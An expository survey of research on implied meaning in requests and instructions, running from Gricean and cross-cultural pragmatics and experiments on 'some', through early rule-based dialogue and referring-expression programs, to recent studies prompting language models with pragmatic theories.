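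The second example is closer to an instruction. Asked how to open a door, a man replies, "If one doesn't open it from the inside, the door won't open." Strictly, this would be true even if the door were nailed shut. Prince shows how the hearer could use Quantity to infer something useful from this answer. Let *p* be "you try to open it from the inside" and *q* be "the door opens".

1. The speaker has said that if not *p*, then not *q*.
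2. That is logically equivalent to "*p* or not *q*".
3. Hearers usually take "A or B" to suggest "not both". So, for all the speaker knows, it isn't the case that you try from the inside and the door stays shut.
4. That is equivalent to saying that, for all he knows, if you try from the inside, the door will open.

The conclusion is weak, but it gives the hearer enough reason to try the other side of the door. Prince admits that Keenan never reported what the hearer believed afterwards, so Prince has to assume that he learned where to try. Quantity may not be needed here either, because someone who asks how to open a door can expect an answer that bears on opening it. The maxim of Relation or the presumption of relevance would therefore rule out the nailed door just as well.

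Prince's reply to the example about the mother is stronger. If nobody expected speakers to be informative, nobody would notice that the man was holding something back, and he would gain no prestige by it. For her, a maxim exists in a community if people draw inferences from seeing it broken, however often they break it. Hearers may notice the secret only because sons usually know where their mothers are, but that doesn't explain why they should count a vague answer as withholding.

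Keenan wrote that speakers meet the maxim when the information is easy to get, but suspend it for news. A hearer who knows this can predict when they will suspend it. It may also help to know who is speaking. *Norm-makers, norm-breakers* (Keenan 1974) describes a norm against affronting people directly, which women in the community often broke. Men dominated the situations that called for indirectness, and women dominated those that called for directness. A visitor who is told to take a parcel to somebody "in the house or at the market" shouldn't assume that the sender is unsure which, but may still have to look in both places.

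Prince says that a researcher who wanted to refute the universality of Quantity would have to find people who draw none of the inferences it supports. Two of her test sentences are directives. English speakers who hear "I'll give you five dollars if you mow the lawn" conclude that they get nothing if they don't mow it. Those who hear "You'll shovel the snow or I'll hit you" conclude that they won't be hit if they shovel. Neither conclusion follows logically. People who drew no such inferences would have much less reason to act on offers and threats.

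### Speaking without vouching for it

Senft (2008), in *The Case*, similarly challenges Quality and Manner, based on 40 months of fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea. Speakers of Kilivila, the islanders' language, have names for eight ways of speaking. The ordinary one is *biga sopa*, which covers joking, lying and indirect talk. The speaker doesn't vouch for what he says in it. If his hearer looks insulted, he can call the remark *sopa*, something he didn't really mean, and etiquette then forbids the hearer to take offence.

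An islander who wants to commit himself to what he says must first announce it with a formula that means "Now I will speak true language!" People rarely do this, partly because someone insulted by the plain words may hire an expert in black magic to kill the speaker. Only a few kinds of talk, such as litigation and the counting of yams at harvest, are presumed true without the announcement.

Senft's description of everyday conversation in Kilivila suggests that speakers expect truth but hold each other to it less firmly, although he concludes that Quality is irrelevant there. He thinks most of what people say in *biga sopa* is probably true, and a hearer who has doubts can say "You are joking". Laughter or silence then confirms the suspicion. Prince had argued that people with no expectation of truth could not use questions and answers or recognise sarcasm, yet the islanders use *sopa* for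 irony and parody.

Trobriand speakers also use irony as a kind of directive. By mocking someone's behaviour in *biga sopa*, a speaker can ask him to correct it at once, and can still take the remark back. The manager who would "be happier if those files weren't here on Monday" has also worded her request so that she can take it back. Her assistant has to guess this, whereas a Trobriand hearer knows that nearly every remark can be taken back.

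### The same request in several languages

Keenan and Senft each describe one community. *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics* (1989) reports a project, led by Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper, that put the same situations to speakers of several languages. Participants were given short written dialogues with a line missing. In one, a student's room-mate has left the kitchen in a mess after a party, and the student has friends coming to dinner. The dialogue includes the room-mate's answer, agreeing to clean up, so the missing line has to be a request.

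The researchers placed each answer on a nine-step scale of directness, from a plain imperative ("Clean up the kitchen") through conventional questions ("Could you clean up the kitchen?") to hints. They compared requests in Argentinian Spanish, Australian English, Canadian French, German and Hebrew. Conventional questions were common in all five, but speakers of Argentinian Spanish and Hebrew were the most direct and speakers of Australian English the least. People also wrote much blunter lines for a policeman who wants a driver to move her car than for a student who wants to borrow lecture notes.

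These differences change what a hearer can infer from the form of a request. A bare imperative is unusual among people who usually ask with "could you", so a room-mate may reasonably wonder whether the speaker is angry, but it is no evidence of anger among people who often use imperatives. The driver who puzzled over "Make the car stop" needed to know how his passenger usually talked. When room-mates come from different countries, the hearer needs to know how people in the speaker's community usually talk.

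A questionnaire records what people think they would say and leaves out the pointing and reaching that accompany real requests. Simeon Floyd, Giovanni Rossi and Nick Enfield avoided both problems in *Getting Others to Do Things* (2020), a collection of studies based on video recordings of everyday life at home and in the village. The eight languages, spoken on five continents, were Cha'palaa, English, Italian, Lao, Murrinhpatha, Polish, Russian and Siwu. Most of the requests were small, such as to pass a knife or move over.

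In *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (2023), Rossi and seven colleagues counted how often people helped or refused when someone needed help, which happened about once every two minutes. In every community people helped far more often than they refused, by about seven to one overall. They tended to give a reason for refusing but seldom gave one for complying.

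Directness varies a good deal, while the response to a small request varies much less. The two findings are compatible because the projects measured different things among different people. A student filling in a questionnaire is choosing words for an awkward favour. Relatives preparing a meal already share a purpose, so they have less need for polite wording. Their situation is closer to Grice's example of two people mending a car.

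### Giving directions on a map

High compliance rates show that hearers are willing, but not how much care speakers take over their instructions. Bethan Davies studied this in *Testing Dialogue Principles in Task-Oriented Dialogues*, using 32 dialogues among 16 people, about four hours of recorded speech from a collection called the Map Task. One person, the giver, had a map with a route on it and had to explain the route so that the other, the follower, could draw it on their own map. The two maps shared only about eight of every eleven landmarks, and neither person could see the other's.

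A giver who comes to a new landmark has a choice. She can ask "Do you have a burnt cottage?" and then give the direction, or she can save a step and just say "Go to the left past the burnt cottage". The second is quicker but fails if the follower has no cottage. Davies wanted to record both what people did and what they left out, so she scored each kind of contribution by the effort it seemed to require:

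| Effort | Example | If done | If missing where needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | A brief "right" | +1 | −4 |
| Moderate | A full reply to a question | +2 | −3 |
| Medium | Querying what the partner has assumed | +3 | −2 |
| High | Volunteering useful information | +4 | −1 |

The total of the minus points measures how many risks the pair took. Davies also scored each finished route for errors, so she could relate the talk to how well it had worked.

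She tested four accounts of why people talk as they do. On her reading of Grice, speakers are rational and efficient, avoiding needless effort and learning from experience. The everyday idea of cooperation predicts that people try hard to be helpful. The psychologist Herbert Clark held that partners minimize their joint effort. The last account, least individual effort, says that speakers do as little as they think they can get away with.

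When givers described a route for the second time, to a new follower, the drawings contained fewer errors and the pair took fewer risks. The pair put in no less effort overall but used it better, for example by checking more often on landmarks that only one map had. Pairs who took more risks made more errors. Pairs who put in a lot of effort did no better than others, but pairs whose partners put in similar amounts did better.

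Davies concludes that least individual effort has the most support, that Gricean cooperation is "reasonably well supported", and that the everyday notion of helpfulness fails. The ranking of the first two is less decisive than it sounds. Her predictions for Grice were a subset of those for least individual effort, so fewer results could support Grice's account. She also used the same two predictions about equal commitment for joint effort and for individual effort, so only the results about risk can separate them. The failure of helpfulness is a firmer finding, because that account predicted that hard work would pay off and that people would take few risks.

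In one dialogue, the giver sends the follower up "to the top of the youth hostel" without asking whether his map shows one. He says there is no youth hostel, and she carries on with "Then about three inches". He has to ask where it was before she explains. If he had presumed that she was giving him everything he needed, he would have searched his map for a building that wasn't on it.

The argument about the eggs on the breakfast table has the same weakness. Davies's recordings suggest that the speaker may also have kept silent to save herself the trouble, trusting the hearer to ask.

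### How strongly "some" suggests "not all"

Linguists have usually worked out what "some" implies from a few invented sentences. Degen (2015), in *Investigating the distribution of some (but not all) implicatures*, took 1,363 uses of the word from recorded telephone calls between strangers. She recruited 243 people online and showed them these uses, each with the ten utterances before it and the same sentence beneath it with "but not all" added after "some". They rated how similar the two sentences were in meaning, from 1 to 7. If the speaker had already conveyed "not all", adding it should change little, and the rating should be high.

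If "some" normally implies "not all", as Grice's idea of a generalized implicature suggests, most ratings should have been near 7. The average was 3.9, and slightly more ratings fell below the midpoint than above it. "I sold some of them" averaged 6.8 and "I like some country music" averaged 6.9, but "That would take some planning" averaged only 1.4.

Many sentences had average ratings close to one end of the scale or the other. If people had spread their answers over the scale at random just because it was there, almost every sentence would have averaged near the middle. Low ratings are harder to interpret when the longer sentence sounds unnatural, as in "That would take some, but not all, planning", and Degen acknowledges that some low ratings may be due to such awkward wording.

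Ratings varied with the wording and the context. Sentences with "some of" averaged 5, while those with plain "some" averaged 3.5. The word "of" usually signals a definite group that both people have in mind, and "not all" makes little sense without such a group. Even so, nearly a quarter of the ratings for "some of" were below the midpoint. Ratings were also higher where removing "some" would have changed the meaning more.

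Degen studied statements, but her results suggest which commands with "some" may not clearly convey "not all." "Move some of the boxes" refers to ten boxes that both people can see, so it conveys "not all" more strongly. "Bring some chairs" doesn't refer to a particular set, so a helper who brings every chair he finds has less reason to think he has brought too many.

### Hearers who read "some" literally

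People also interpret the same sentence differently. In *Most pragmatic responses to underinformative some-statements are associated with scalar implicatures*, published online in December 2025, Bull-Morales, Noveck and Bott asked people to judge whether each of ten sentences like "Some elephants are mammals" was true or false. Someone who reads "some" literally should answer "true". The researchers called a person consistent if at least nine of their ten answers were the same.

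| | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 52 | 103 | 100 |
| Consistent | 22 | 62 | 67 |
| Of these, answered "true" | 16 | 43 | 49 |
| Of these, answered "false" | 6 | 19 | 18 |

Someone answering at random would count as consistent only about 2% of the time, so most of these people had a settled way of interpreting the sentences, at least for one session. More than two thirds of them interpreted the sentences literally.

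Bull-Morales and colleagues mainly asked whether answering "false" means that a person has inferred "not all". Mikhail Kissine and Philippe De Brabanter had cast doubt on this in 2023. They showed people a picture of an athlete who had scored with all twelve balls, along with the sentence "The player scored with some balls". Many who rejected the sentence then chose "some, maybe all" as its meaning. Bull-Morales and colleagues think the picture misled participants, because "some, but not all" didn't match it. In their own experiments, which used no pictures, 61% to 74% of "false" answers were paired with "some but not all", and 10% to 19% with the literal meaning.

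The literal readers were less clear-cut than the table suggests. In the second experiment, people who consistently answered "true" chose the literal meaning, worded as "at least some", only 52% of the time. In the third experiment, which worded it as "some and maybe all", the figure was 78%. Some people may have disliked the phrase "at least some", or may have reread the sentence when the options appeared. So people can answer consistently even though the meaning they choose depends on how the options are worded.

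Judith Pijnacker, Peter Hagoort and colleagues gave sentences of the same kind to autistic adults of normal intelligence in *Pragmatic Inferences in High-Functioning Adults with Autism and Asperger Syndrome* (2009). As a group, these adults inferred "not all" from "some" about as often as the comparison group did, although clinicians often describe difficulty with implied meaning as part of autism. "Some" may be an easy case because the stronger word "all" is always available for comparison, whereas understanding a hint such as "My coffee cup is empty" depends on working out what the speaker wants.

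People have little reason to care about the difference between "some" and "all" in sentences about elephants, so these experiments may exaggerate how much people would differ over a real order. A helper who can see that the van holds six boxes has better evidence of what the speaker wants than his own habits with "some". If he can't see the van, the speaker can't be sure whether he will leave any boxes behind, but she can easily name a number.

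### How ordinary people read rules

Someone who writes a rule for the public can't adjust it to each reader. US courts often say they give a statute its ordinary meaning, and they use traditional canons of interpretation to find it. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside* (2022), Kevin Tobia, Brian Slocum and Victoria Nourse tested whether ordinary people read rules according to those canons. They gave short invented rules to about 4,500 people in the United States, along with a group of law students, and asked how the rules applied to particular cases. Each rule had features that would lead a judge to use a given canon.

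Support varied among the canons, which is awkward for a court that applies them all in the name of ordinary meaning. The survey also found habits that no traditional canon covers. People tended to limit words like "all" and "any" to the cases the rule seemed to be about. If a sign at an office entrance read "All bags must be searched", for example, they would presumably not expect the guards to search bags in the shop next door. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse call the general tendency an intuitive anti-literalism.

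Poggi argued, using evidence from disputes, that nobody can know in advance whether a judge will read a law by the maxims. The survey helps to settle a point that those court cases left open, because it covers people with no stake in a dispute, and they share some expectations about what a rule leaves unsaid. But a minority still read the rule differently, and the writer of a staff handbook has to expect some of them among her employees.

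## Programs built on Grice's maxims, 1979 to 2000

Most readers of a staff handbook can guess much of what its writer left out. A computer in 1980 had only the expectations its programmer had typed in, so the programs of the next twenty years show how much of Grice's theory people managed to state explicitly and how much they had to supply themselves.

### Guessing a traveller's plan

A program that helps someone with a task has to know what the person is doing when they speak to it. Allen and Perrault address this problem in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*. Their program played the clerk at a railway station. When a traveler asked "When does the Montreal train leave?", it gave the time and also the gate, which the traveler hadn't asked for. When a traveler asked "The 3:15 train to Windsor?", which isn't a full sentence, it gave the gate.

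The program treated each question as a step in a plan. It knew of two plans, boarding a train and meeting one, and the conditions for each. Its reasoning about the first question went roughly like this:

1. The traveller has asked when the Montreal train leaves, so he wants to know the departure time.
2. That would help him if he plans to board the train. If he were meeting one, he would need an arrival time.
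3. So he is probably planning to board.
4. To board, he has to be at the right gate at the right time.
5. Nothing shows that he knows the gate.
6. So I should tell him the time and the gate.

Often several chains of reasoning were possible, so the program scored them and pursued the most promising one. The same method can distinguish two uses of "Do you know when the train leaves?" A traveller who asks this is requesting the time, but a parent leaving a child at the station may be asking a real yes-or-no question, to check that the child knows.

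None of these steps involves a maxim. The traveller's plan serves the same function as the purpose of the exchange in Grice's cooperative principle. The program also cooperates more than Grice required, because it adopts the traveller's goal and tries to remove any obstacles to it.

*Reasoning About Implicature* (1987), a University of Pittsburgh dissertation, argues that Grice's theory makes no detailed, testable predictions, and builds a theory of implicature on plans. If you direct a stranger to a petrol station, you imply that it is open. The stranger's plan explains this easily, because he can't buy petrol at a closed station. In *Conversational Implicatures in Indirect Replies*, Green and Carberry also used plans, together with expectations about how a conversation will continue, to work out what people convey by indirect answers like "I have to work".

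Allen and Perrault had to write the plans, the conditions, the rules of inference and the scoring by hand. This was manageable because people at their imaginary train station wanted only two things. The program would have misread anyone with another goal, giving a trainspotter who asked about the Montreal train directions for boarding it. The reasons for telling a colleague to clean up a folder could not be listed so briefly.

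### Correcting a false impression

Jerrold Kaplan's CO-OP, developed at the University of Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, answered English questions from a database and needed much less knowledge of its users. Suppose someone asks which students failed a computing course in spring 1977, when the department didn't offer it. "None" is true, but the questioner will conclude that everyone passed. CO-OP told the questioner that the course hadn't been offered.

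To do this, CO-OP turned the question into a network of linked sets, here the students, the failing grades, the course and the term. Someone who asks the question normally presumes that no connected part of the network is empty. So when the full query found nothing, the program checked the smaller parts and reported one that was also empty. Under Grice's maxim of Quantity, "None" misleads because a cooperative speaker who knew that the course hadn't run would have said so.

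Kaplan could do this with an ordinary database and the structure of the question, without any information about why the user was asking. To move CO-OP to another subject, he mainly had to supply new vocabulary.

Kaplan's check would work for commands too. Suppose a user types "Delete the drafts in the March folder" when there is no March folder. If the program replies "0 files deleted", she may think the folder held no drafts. A program with Kaplan's check would tell her the folder doesn't exist. But if the folder exists and contains forty drafts she will need on Friday, the check would not detect a problem, because it covers only her presumption that the things she mentions exist.

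### Scales and second thoughts

"Some" and "all" form a fixed scale, so saying "some" usually implies "not all." In her 1985 dissertation, Julia Hirschberg argued that people draw the same kind of inference from any ordering that the context makes relevant. If a collector is asked whether he got Paul Newman's autograph and answers that he got Joanne Woodward's, he implies that he didn't get Newman's, because both people are ranking autographs in that conversation. The stages of a process work the same way, so answering "Have you posted the letter?" with "I've written it" implies that the letter hasn't been posted.

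Under her rule, a speaker who affirms one value in an ordering conveys that the higher values are false or that he doesn't know whether they are true. A speaker who denies a value conveys that the lower ones are true or that he doesn't know. Someone who is told to move some files and replies, "I've copied them," therefore implies that he hasn't deleted the originals. A program can apply this rule, but someone must first give it the ordering, which in this example is copying and then deleting.

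Marcu and Hirst, in *A Uniform Treatment of Pragmatic Inferences in Simple and Complex Utterances*, complained that in Hirschberg's account and Green's, an implicature could never be withdrawn once the program had generated it. They wrote a program in the language Lisp that gave each piece of information one of three strengths:

| Strength | Example | If later words contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | What the speaker actually said | The text is inconsistent |
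| Awkward to withdraw | "John regrets that Mary came", so Mary came | The program drops the inference, but the text sounds wrong |
| Easy to withdraw | "John does not regret that Mary came", so Mary came | The program drops the inference |

The last row covers scalar implicatures. When the program receives "Some of the boys went to the theatre", a rule adds, at the lowest strength, that not many, not most and not all of them went. The next sentence, "In fact all of them went to the theatre", is certain, and a second rule derives from it that most and many went. Certain information overrides weak information, so the program withdraws all three implicatures. The correction can also come later. In another of their examples, "John is not a bachelor" suggests that John is an adult, and the program withdraws this two sentences later, when it is told that he is five.

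Marcu (1994), in *A Formalism and an Algorithm for Computing Pragmatic Inferences and Detecting Infelicities*, applies the idea to a request. "Give me that book, please" implies that the speaker wants it now, whereas "Give me that book when you finish it" doesn't. But the thesis lists no requests among the examples run through the program.

The program also didn't read English. A person had to translate each sentence into logic and write the rules that produced the inferences. The rule for "some" applied whenever the word occurred, although Degen later found that telephone callers often said "some" without conveying "not all". Marcu and Hirst had made explicit how to give up an inference, but their program had no way to determine whether a hearer should have drawn it.

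### Taking an answer as agreement

A person who gives an order also has to work out from the reply whether the hearer has accepted it. Walker (1996), in *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference*, studied this in 55 dialogues from five hours of recordings of a radio show on which callers asked for financial advice. The adviser tells one caller to put her money into a two-and-a-half-year certificate, and she answers, "Put that in a 2 and a half year." He takes her to have agreed, although she hasn't said that she will do it.

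Walker explains this with a collaborative principle, which says that anyone who notices that the other person believes something different must show it at the first opportunity. A hearer who objects to an order should therefore say so in his next turn. If he instead says "okay", repeats the order or moves on, the speaker may conclude by default that he accepts it.

Rejection is harder to detect, because a reply can reject a claim without contradicting it. If A says, "There's a man in the garage," and B answers, "There's something in the garage," B's remark follows logically from A's. But by pointedly saying less than he could have, B implies that it isn't a man, and so rejects A's claim. On the usual view, context blocks an implicature that conflicts with what someone has already said, which would block this one. Walker's model therefore has to allow the inference, and it separates what people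 infer by default from what follows logically.

Intonation also helps show whether a reply accepts or queries a remark. Walker looked at replies that added no new information and came straight after the other person's remark. Of the 67 whose final pitch she classified, the 24 that ended on a high rise queried the remark and the others accepted it. A hearer can query an order with "Move the boxes?" or accept it with "Move the boxes", but a program that receives only text depends on the hearer to type the question mark.

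The default assumption that a hearer agrees unless he objects is only as reliable as hearers' habit of objecting promptly. An employee who thinks an order is a mistake but doesn't like to contradict his boss will leave her believing that he agrees.

### Choosing how to describe a box

Robert Dale and Ehud Reiter wanted a program that could act as the speaker and refer to an object in an instruction without suggesting anything unintended. If a room has only one table, "Sit by the table" is enough, and someone told to sit by the brown wooden table may wonder why its colour and material matter.

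Dale and Reiter (1994), in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, set three conditions for a good description of an object. The description must be true of the object, it must exclude every other object the hearer is attending to (the "distractors"), and the hearer must be able to tell that it does both.

Read strictly, Grice's advice to be brief requires the program to find the shortest such description. The obvious method is to try each property alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on. With ten available properties and a description that needs three, the program may have to check 175 combinations. With fifty properties and a description that needs five, it may have to check more than two million. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method for such problems stays fast in the worst cases.

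Dale and Reiter recommended the incremental algorithm instead, which doesn't look for the shortest description at all:

1. Start with an empty description, the set of distractors, and a list of attributes in a fixed order of preference.
2. Take the next attribute on the list and find the object's value for it, beginning with the everyday word ("dog" and not "chihuahua"). Choose a more specific value only if the hearer can recognise it and it excludes more distractors.
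3. If the value excludes at least one remaining distractor, add it to the description and cross off the distractors it excludes. Otherwise, leave it out.
4. If no distractors remain, stop. Add the type of object, which supplies the noun, if it isn't in the description yet.
5. If some remain, go back to step 2. Never remove a value once it is in. If the list runs out, report failure.

Suppose that four things are standing in a hall and the program has to tell someone to move A.

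| Object | Type | Colour | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | box | red | small |
| B | box | blue | large |
| C | box | red | large |
| D | bag | red | small |

If the order of preference is type, colour, size, the program proceeds as follows:

| Attribute | Value | Excludes | Distractors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | box | D | B, C |
| Colour | red | B | C |
| Size | small | C | none |

The program produces "Move the small red box," although "the small box" would have been enough because both other boxes are large. It added "red" to exclude B before it checked size, and it can't remove a word it has already added. If size had come before colour on the list, it would have produced the shorter phrase.

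Dale and Reiter accepted this for two reasons. First, the method is fast, because the work depends on the number of distractors and the length of the description, not on how many attributes are available. Second, people over-describe too. Shown a white bird, a black cup and a white cup, and asked to identify the bird, they typically say "the white bird". Thomas Pechmann found in eye-tracking experiments that people begin speaking before they have looked at everything. A speaker who notices the black cup first may say "white" to exclude it, then need "bird" to exclude the white cup. "Bird" alone would have been enough, but she has already said "white".

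The algorithm reproduces this only if colour comes before type. If type comes first, as in the lists in Dale and Reiter's own examples, "bird" excludes both cups and the program produces "the bird". So the resemblance to human speakers depends on the order someone chose for the list.

Besides that list, a person also had to specify which words are everyday ones and what the user can recognise. Dale and Reiter used the algorithm in IDAS, a system that wrote help texts for complex electronic machinery. They chose its list, which begins with type, colour and label, by looking at the equipment. IDAS treated any property that was true of an object as one the user could see, but a user may not recognise such a property. In a transcript of two people assembling garden furniture, the printed instructions mentioned a "lag screw", and one of the pair often had to explain to the other that this meant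 the long screw.

They also suggested that the maxims may only approximate a more general principle, that hearers look for a reason when a speaker uses unexpected words. If so, a program that talks as people do should cause fewer false implicatures than one that is strictly brief.

Oberlander, in *Do the Right Thing... but Expect the Unexpected*, objected that what people usually write isn't always what readers expect. When people complete "John gave the book to Bill so he…", they nearly always use "he" for John. But in reading-time experiments, people read such sentences faster when "he" is Bill. A program that copies human writers will copy this mismatch. Oberlander accepted that the algorithm might still be right for descriptions like "the small red box", since his evidence concerned pronouns.

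Dale and Reiter later went further in *The Role of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, calling it a mistake to treat the maxims as directives. They argue that a program should have a list of goals and look for words that achieve each one. In "Sit by the newly-painted table", an example they credit to Bonnie Webber, the speaker can have two goals, to identify the table and to warn the hearer to keep her elbows off it. They conclude that, for a speaker, the maxims together amount to "Don't include elements that don't do anything", and that a program that works from goals will leave out such elements without instructions to do so.

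The hearer has to work out why the speaker used each word, and the answer depends on the setting. In "Give me the Staedtler pen," the brand name may show that the speaker likes that brand, but in a stockroom where people sort pens by manufacturer, it only identifies the pen.

### Cutting a square to make triangles

Barbara Di Eugenio and Bonnie Webber studied instructions as part of a University of Pennsylvania project to make animated figures follow them. One of Di Eugenio's examples is "Cut the square in half to create two triangles." Any straight line through the centre cuts a square in half, but only the two diagonals create triangles, so the stated purpose limits the choice to those two cuts.

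The program needed a library listing what each action achieves and the more specific forms it can take. It looked up the stated purpose, found that cutting along a diagonal produces two triangles, and checked that this is a way of cutting a square in half. Relevance theorists would say that the hearer has narrowed the meaning of "cut". But the speaker has given the reason for narrowing it, so the program didn't have to estimate effect or effort.

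The hearer can also use a stated purpose to infer where things are. "Go into the kitchen to get me the coffee urn" leads him to expect the urn to be in the kitchen. "Go into the kitchen to wash the coffee urn" doesn't, since he may be carrying it already.

This is the closest any of these programs came to a method for carrying out commands, but it depended on a library in which someone had recorded what cutting along a diagonal produces. "Clean up the project folder before the demo" only hints at its purpose. To work it out, a program would have needed an entry recording that clients may see the folder on a large screen during a demo, so it shouldn't contain embarrassing photographs.

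### "Do the right thing"

At a symposium on computing implicatures at Stanford in March 1996, Robert Frederking argued that Grice's maxims are too vague to implement and amount to little more than "Do the right thing". The participants named this Spike Lee's Maxim, after the director of the film with that title.

Davis objected that the maxims predict implicatures that nobody draws. Frederking objected, more practically, that two programmers can write quite different programs and both claim to have followed Grice, so the claim is little guide to what a program does. Dale and Reiter's work supports Frederking. They compared four readings of brevity, which require different amounts of computation and can produce different descriptions of the same object, and Grice's text gives no reason to prefer any of them.

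Some parts of the theory are less vague than others. Saarland University's *Conversational Maxims*, a page from a course on computational semantics, uses automated inference to reject readings that would have the speaker break a maxim. A program can do this where logic settles the matter, for example when a reading contradicts something already established. Kaplan's check for empty sets was just as definite. Frederking's complaint applies most strongly to "Be relevant". In the railway station program and IDAS, programmers had decided what was relevant before anyone used the system, through two plans in the first and partly through the list of preferred attributes in the second.

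### What probabilistic models kept

Allen and Perrault set the scores for a speaker's possible intentions by hand. From the 1990s, researchers increasingly used probabilities instead, which programs could learn from examples. Researchers kept the idea of weighing several possible intentions, and the idea that a hearer compares what the speaker said with what she could have said.

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman's 2012 model of reference keeps both. Suppose there is a blue box, a blue bag and a red box on a table, and the speaker may use only one word, "blue", "red", "box" or "bag". She says "blue". Taken literally, this fits the box and the bag equally well. But if she had wanted the blue bag, she could have said "bag", which fits only one object. The model assumes that a speaker chooses each word in proportion to the chance that a literal-minded hearer would then pick the right object:

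- For the blue bag, "blue" gives a chance of 1/2 and "bag" gives 1, so she says "blue" with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3.
- For the blue box, "blue" and "box" each give 1/2, so she says "blue" with probability 1/2.

If the speaker was equally likely to want any of the objects, the probability that she means the blue box is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 60%. The incremental algorithm would have found that no single word identifies the blue box and added a second. The probabilistic hearer favors the blue box and can measure how weak that preference is, so it can ask before doing anything it can't undo. Someone still has to list the objects and the words the speaker might have used.

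Models that learn from large amounts of text do not use those lists, plans or scales. They can respond to requests that no programmer foresaw, but they lack an explicit record of reasons. With the railway program, someone who wondered why it had mentioned the gate could trace the remark to a condition for boarding a train, and correct the condition if it was wrong.

Hand-written rules survived mainly where people agreed to write in a restricted language. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (Gao, 2019) describes several such languages and proposes adding implicatures to them as conclusions that later sentences can override. One of them, Attempto Controlled English, removes ambiguity by fixing a single reading in advance. In "A customer enters a card with a code", the phrase "with a code" always describes how the customer enters the card, never which card it is. By the same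 rule, an order to delete the folder with the drafts would mean using the drafts to delete the folder.

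## Language models prompted with the maxims or with relevance theory

A large language model is a program trained to predict how text continues. The easiest way to give it a theory of conversation is to describe the theory in the prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Researchers tried this, or something close to it, in five studies from 2025 and 2026, and reported some gain in all of them.

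The gain may not come from Grice's theory, since models often do better on a test when the prompt simply asks for reasoning before the answer. Describing the theory also gives the model a hint that the literal meaning may not be the intended one. To show that the theory itself helps, an experimenter has to compare prompts that describe it with prompts that ask for reasoning, or give the hint, without mentioning Grice.

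### Explaining a theory or only naming it

*Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) is the most thorough comparison. It uses 520 multiple-choice questions from PRAGMEGA, an English test of implied meaning. The questions cover deceit, indirect speech, irony, metaphor and broken maxims. Those on indirect speech are the closest to commands. In one, Nate is about to leave the house when his wife points at a full bag of garbage and asks, "Are you going out?" The right answer is that she wants him to take the garbage out.

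The Gricean prompt explained the cooperative principle and the four maxims. It added that when the literal words don't fit a maxim, a hearer who notices this looks for something else the speaker must mean. The relevance theory prompt explained how hearers balance effect against effort. Shorter prompts only named a theory and asked the model to think in line with it.

After reviewers raised doubts, Sato and colleagues added control prompts. Some named a real theory unrelated to the task, such as X-bar theory, which concerns the structure of phrases. Others used made-up theories, such as "Distance-Primacy" theory, according to which anything said within 50 centimetres of the hearer is a command, whatever the speaker intended.

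They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B, phi-4 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The averages below give each of the six models equal weight.

| Prompt | Average of six models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 71.1% | 84.2% |
| Think step by step | 70.8% | 87.7% |
| Make a plan, then solve | 70.7% | 86.9% |
| Grice's theory, explained | 78.3% | 94.0% |
| Relevance theory, explained | 77.0% | 93.5% |
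| Grice's theory, named | 72.9% | 90.2% |
| Relevance theory, named | 72.8% | 89.2% |
| Distance theory (invented), named | 71.8% | 90.0% |
| Distance theory (invented), explained | 67.8% | 86.9% |
| X-bar theory, named | 65.1% | 81.2% |

Models scored about seven points higher when the prompt explained Grice's theory than when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. Only naming the theory raised scores by about two points over the same baseline, and naming a theory that doesn't exist raised them by one, so a prompt with only the name gains little from Grice in particular. The content of an explanation matters, since explaining the silly distance theory lowered scores and explaining the real theories raised them.

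But the Gricean explanation, unlike the controls, includes the hint that the speaker may mean "something more or different than the literal meaning". Sato and colleagues chose these five kinds of question because they deal with non-literal meaning, so the hint is good advice for nearly the whole test. They didn't test the hint alone, which might have produced much of the gain. A test of non-literal meaning also can't show whether the prompt would lead a model to look for hidden meanings in a plain request like "Close the door".

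On the indirect speech questions, explaining a theory worked about as well as only naming it. The six models averaged 80% with step-by-step reasoning, 88% with Grice's theory explained and 87% with it only named. With relevance theory, they averaged 87% when it was explained and 88% when it was only named. Sato and colleagues published only overall scores for the control prompts, so the invented theories might have done as well on these questions.

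On irony, much of the strongest model's improvement came from step-by-step reasoning without either theory. That model, GPT-4o, answered 69% of the irony questions correctly with no reasoning, 86% with step-by-step reasoning and 92% with either theory explained.

Prompts based on Grice's theory did slightly better overall than prompts based on relevance theory. Sato and colleagues suspect this is because Grice's theory appears more often in the models' training text, and they don't take the result as evidence that it is the better theory. They also note that they haven't tested whether their prompts help a model follow instructions.

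### Supplying the alternatives

In earlier programs, a person had to list the other things a speaker could have said or meant. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) had a language model generate these alternatives instead. The other steps in their programs follow a theory.

One program deals with unusual wording. It receives the speaker's words and two situations she might mean, one typical and one unusual, and proceeds as follows:

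1. For each situation, the language model writes three natural ways to describe it.
2. If any of these is simpler than what the speaker said, the program rules that situation out.
3. From the situations that remain, it picks the likelier one.

Tsvilodub and colleagues used statements, but a passenger's command to a driver, "Make the car stop", can illustrate their method. For ordinary braking, the model would suggest "Stop the car", which is simpler than the passenger's words, so the program rules out braking. Running the car up a grassy bank has no such short description, so the program keeps that interpretation.

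The test used 15 short stories with phrases like "cause to die". Asked directly, the language model nearly always picked the typical situation, even after unusual wording. The program picked the unusual situation about 80% of the time after unusual wording, and the typical one about 80% of the time after plain wording. Here the theory clearly changed the result, but the model wasn't asked to reason before answering the direct question, so a prompt to think step by step might have closed some of the gap.

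The program's mistakes with plain wording matter because most requests are plainly worded. If one request in ten has unusual wording and an unusual meaning, the direct question would get about 90% of all requests right and the program about 80%. The program also has no information about the speaker, so it would misread most long requests from a habitually wordy person.

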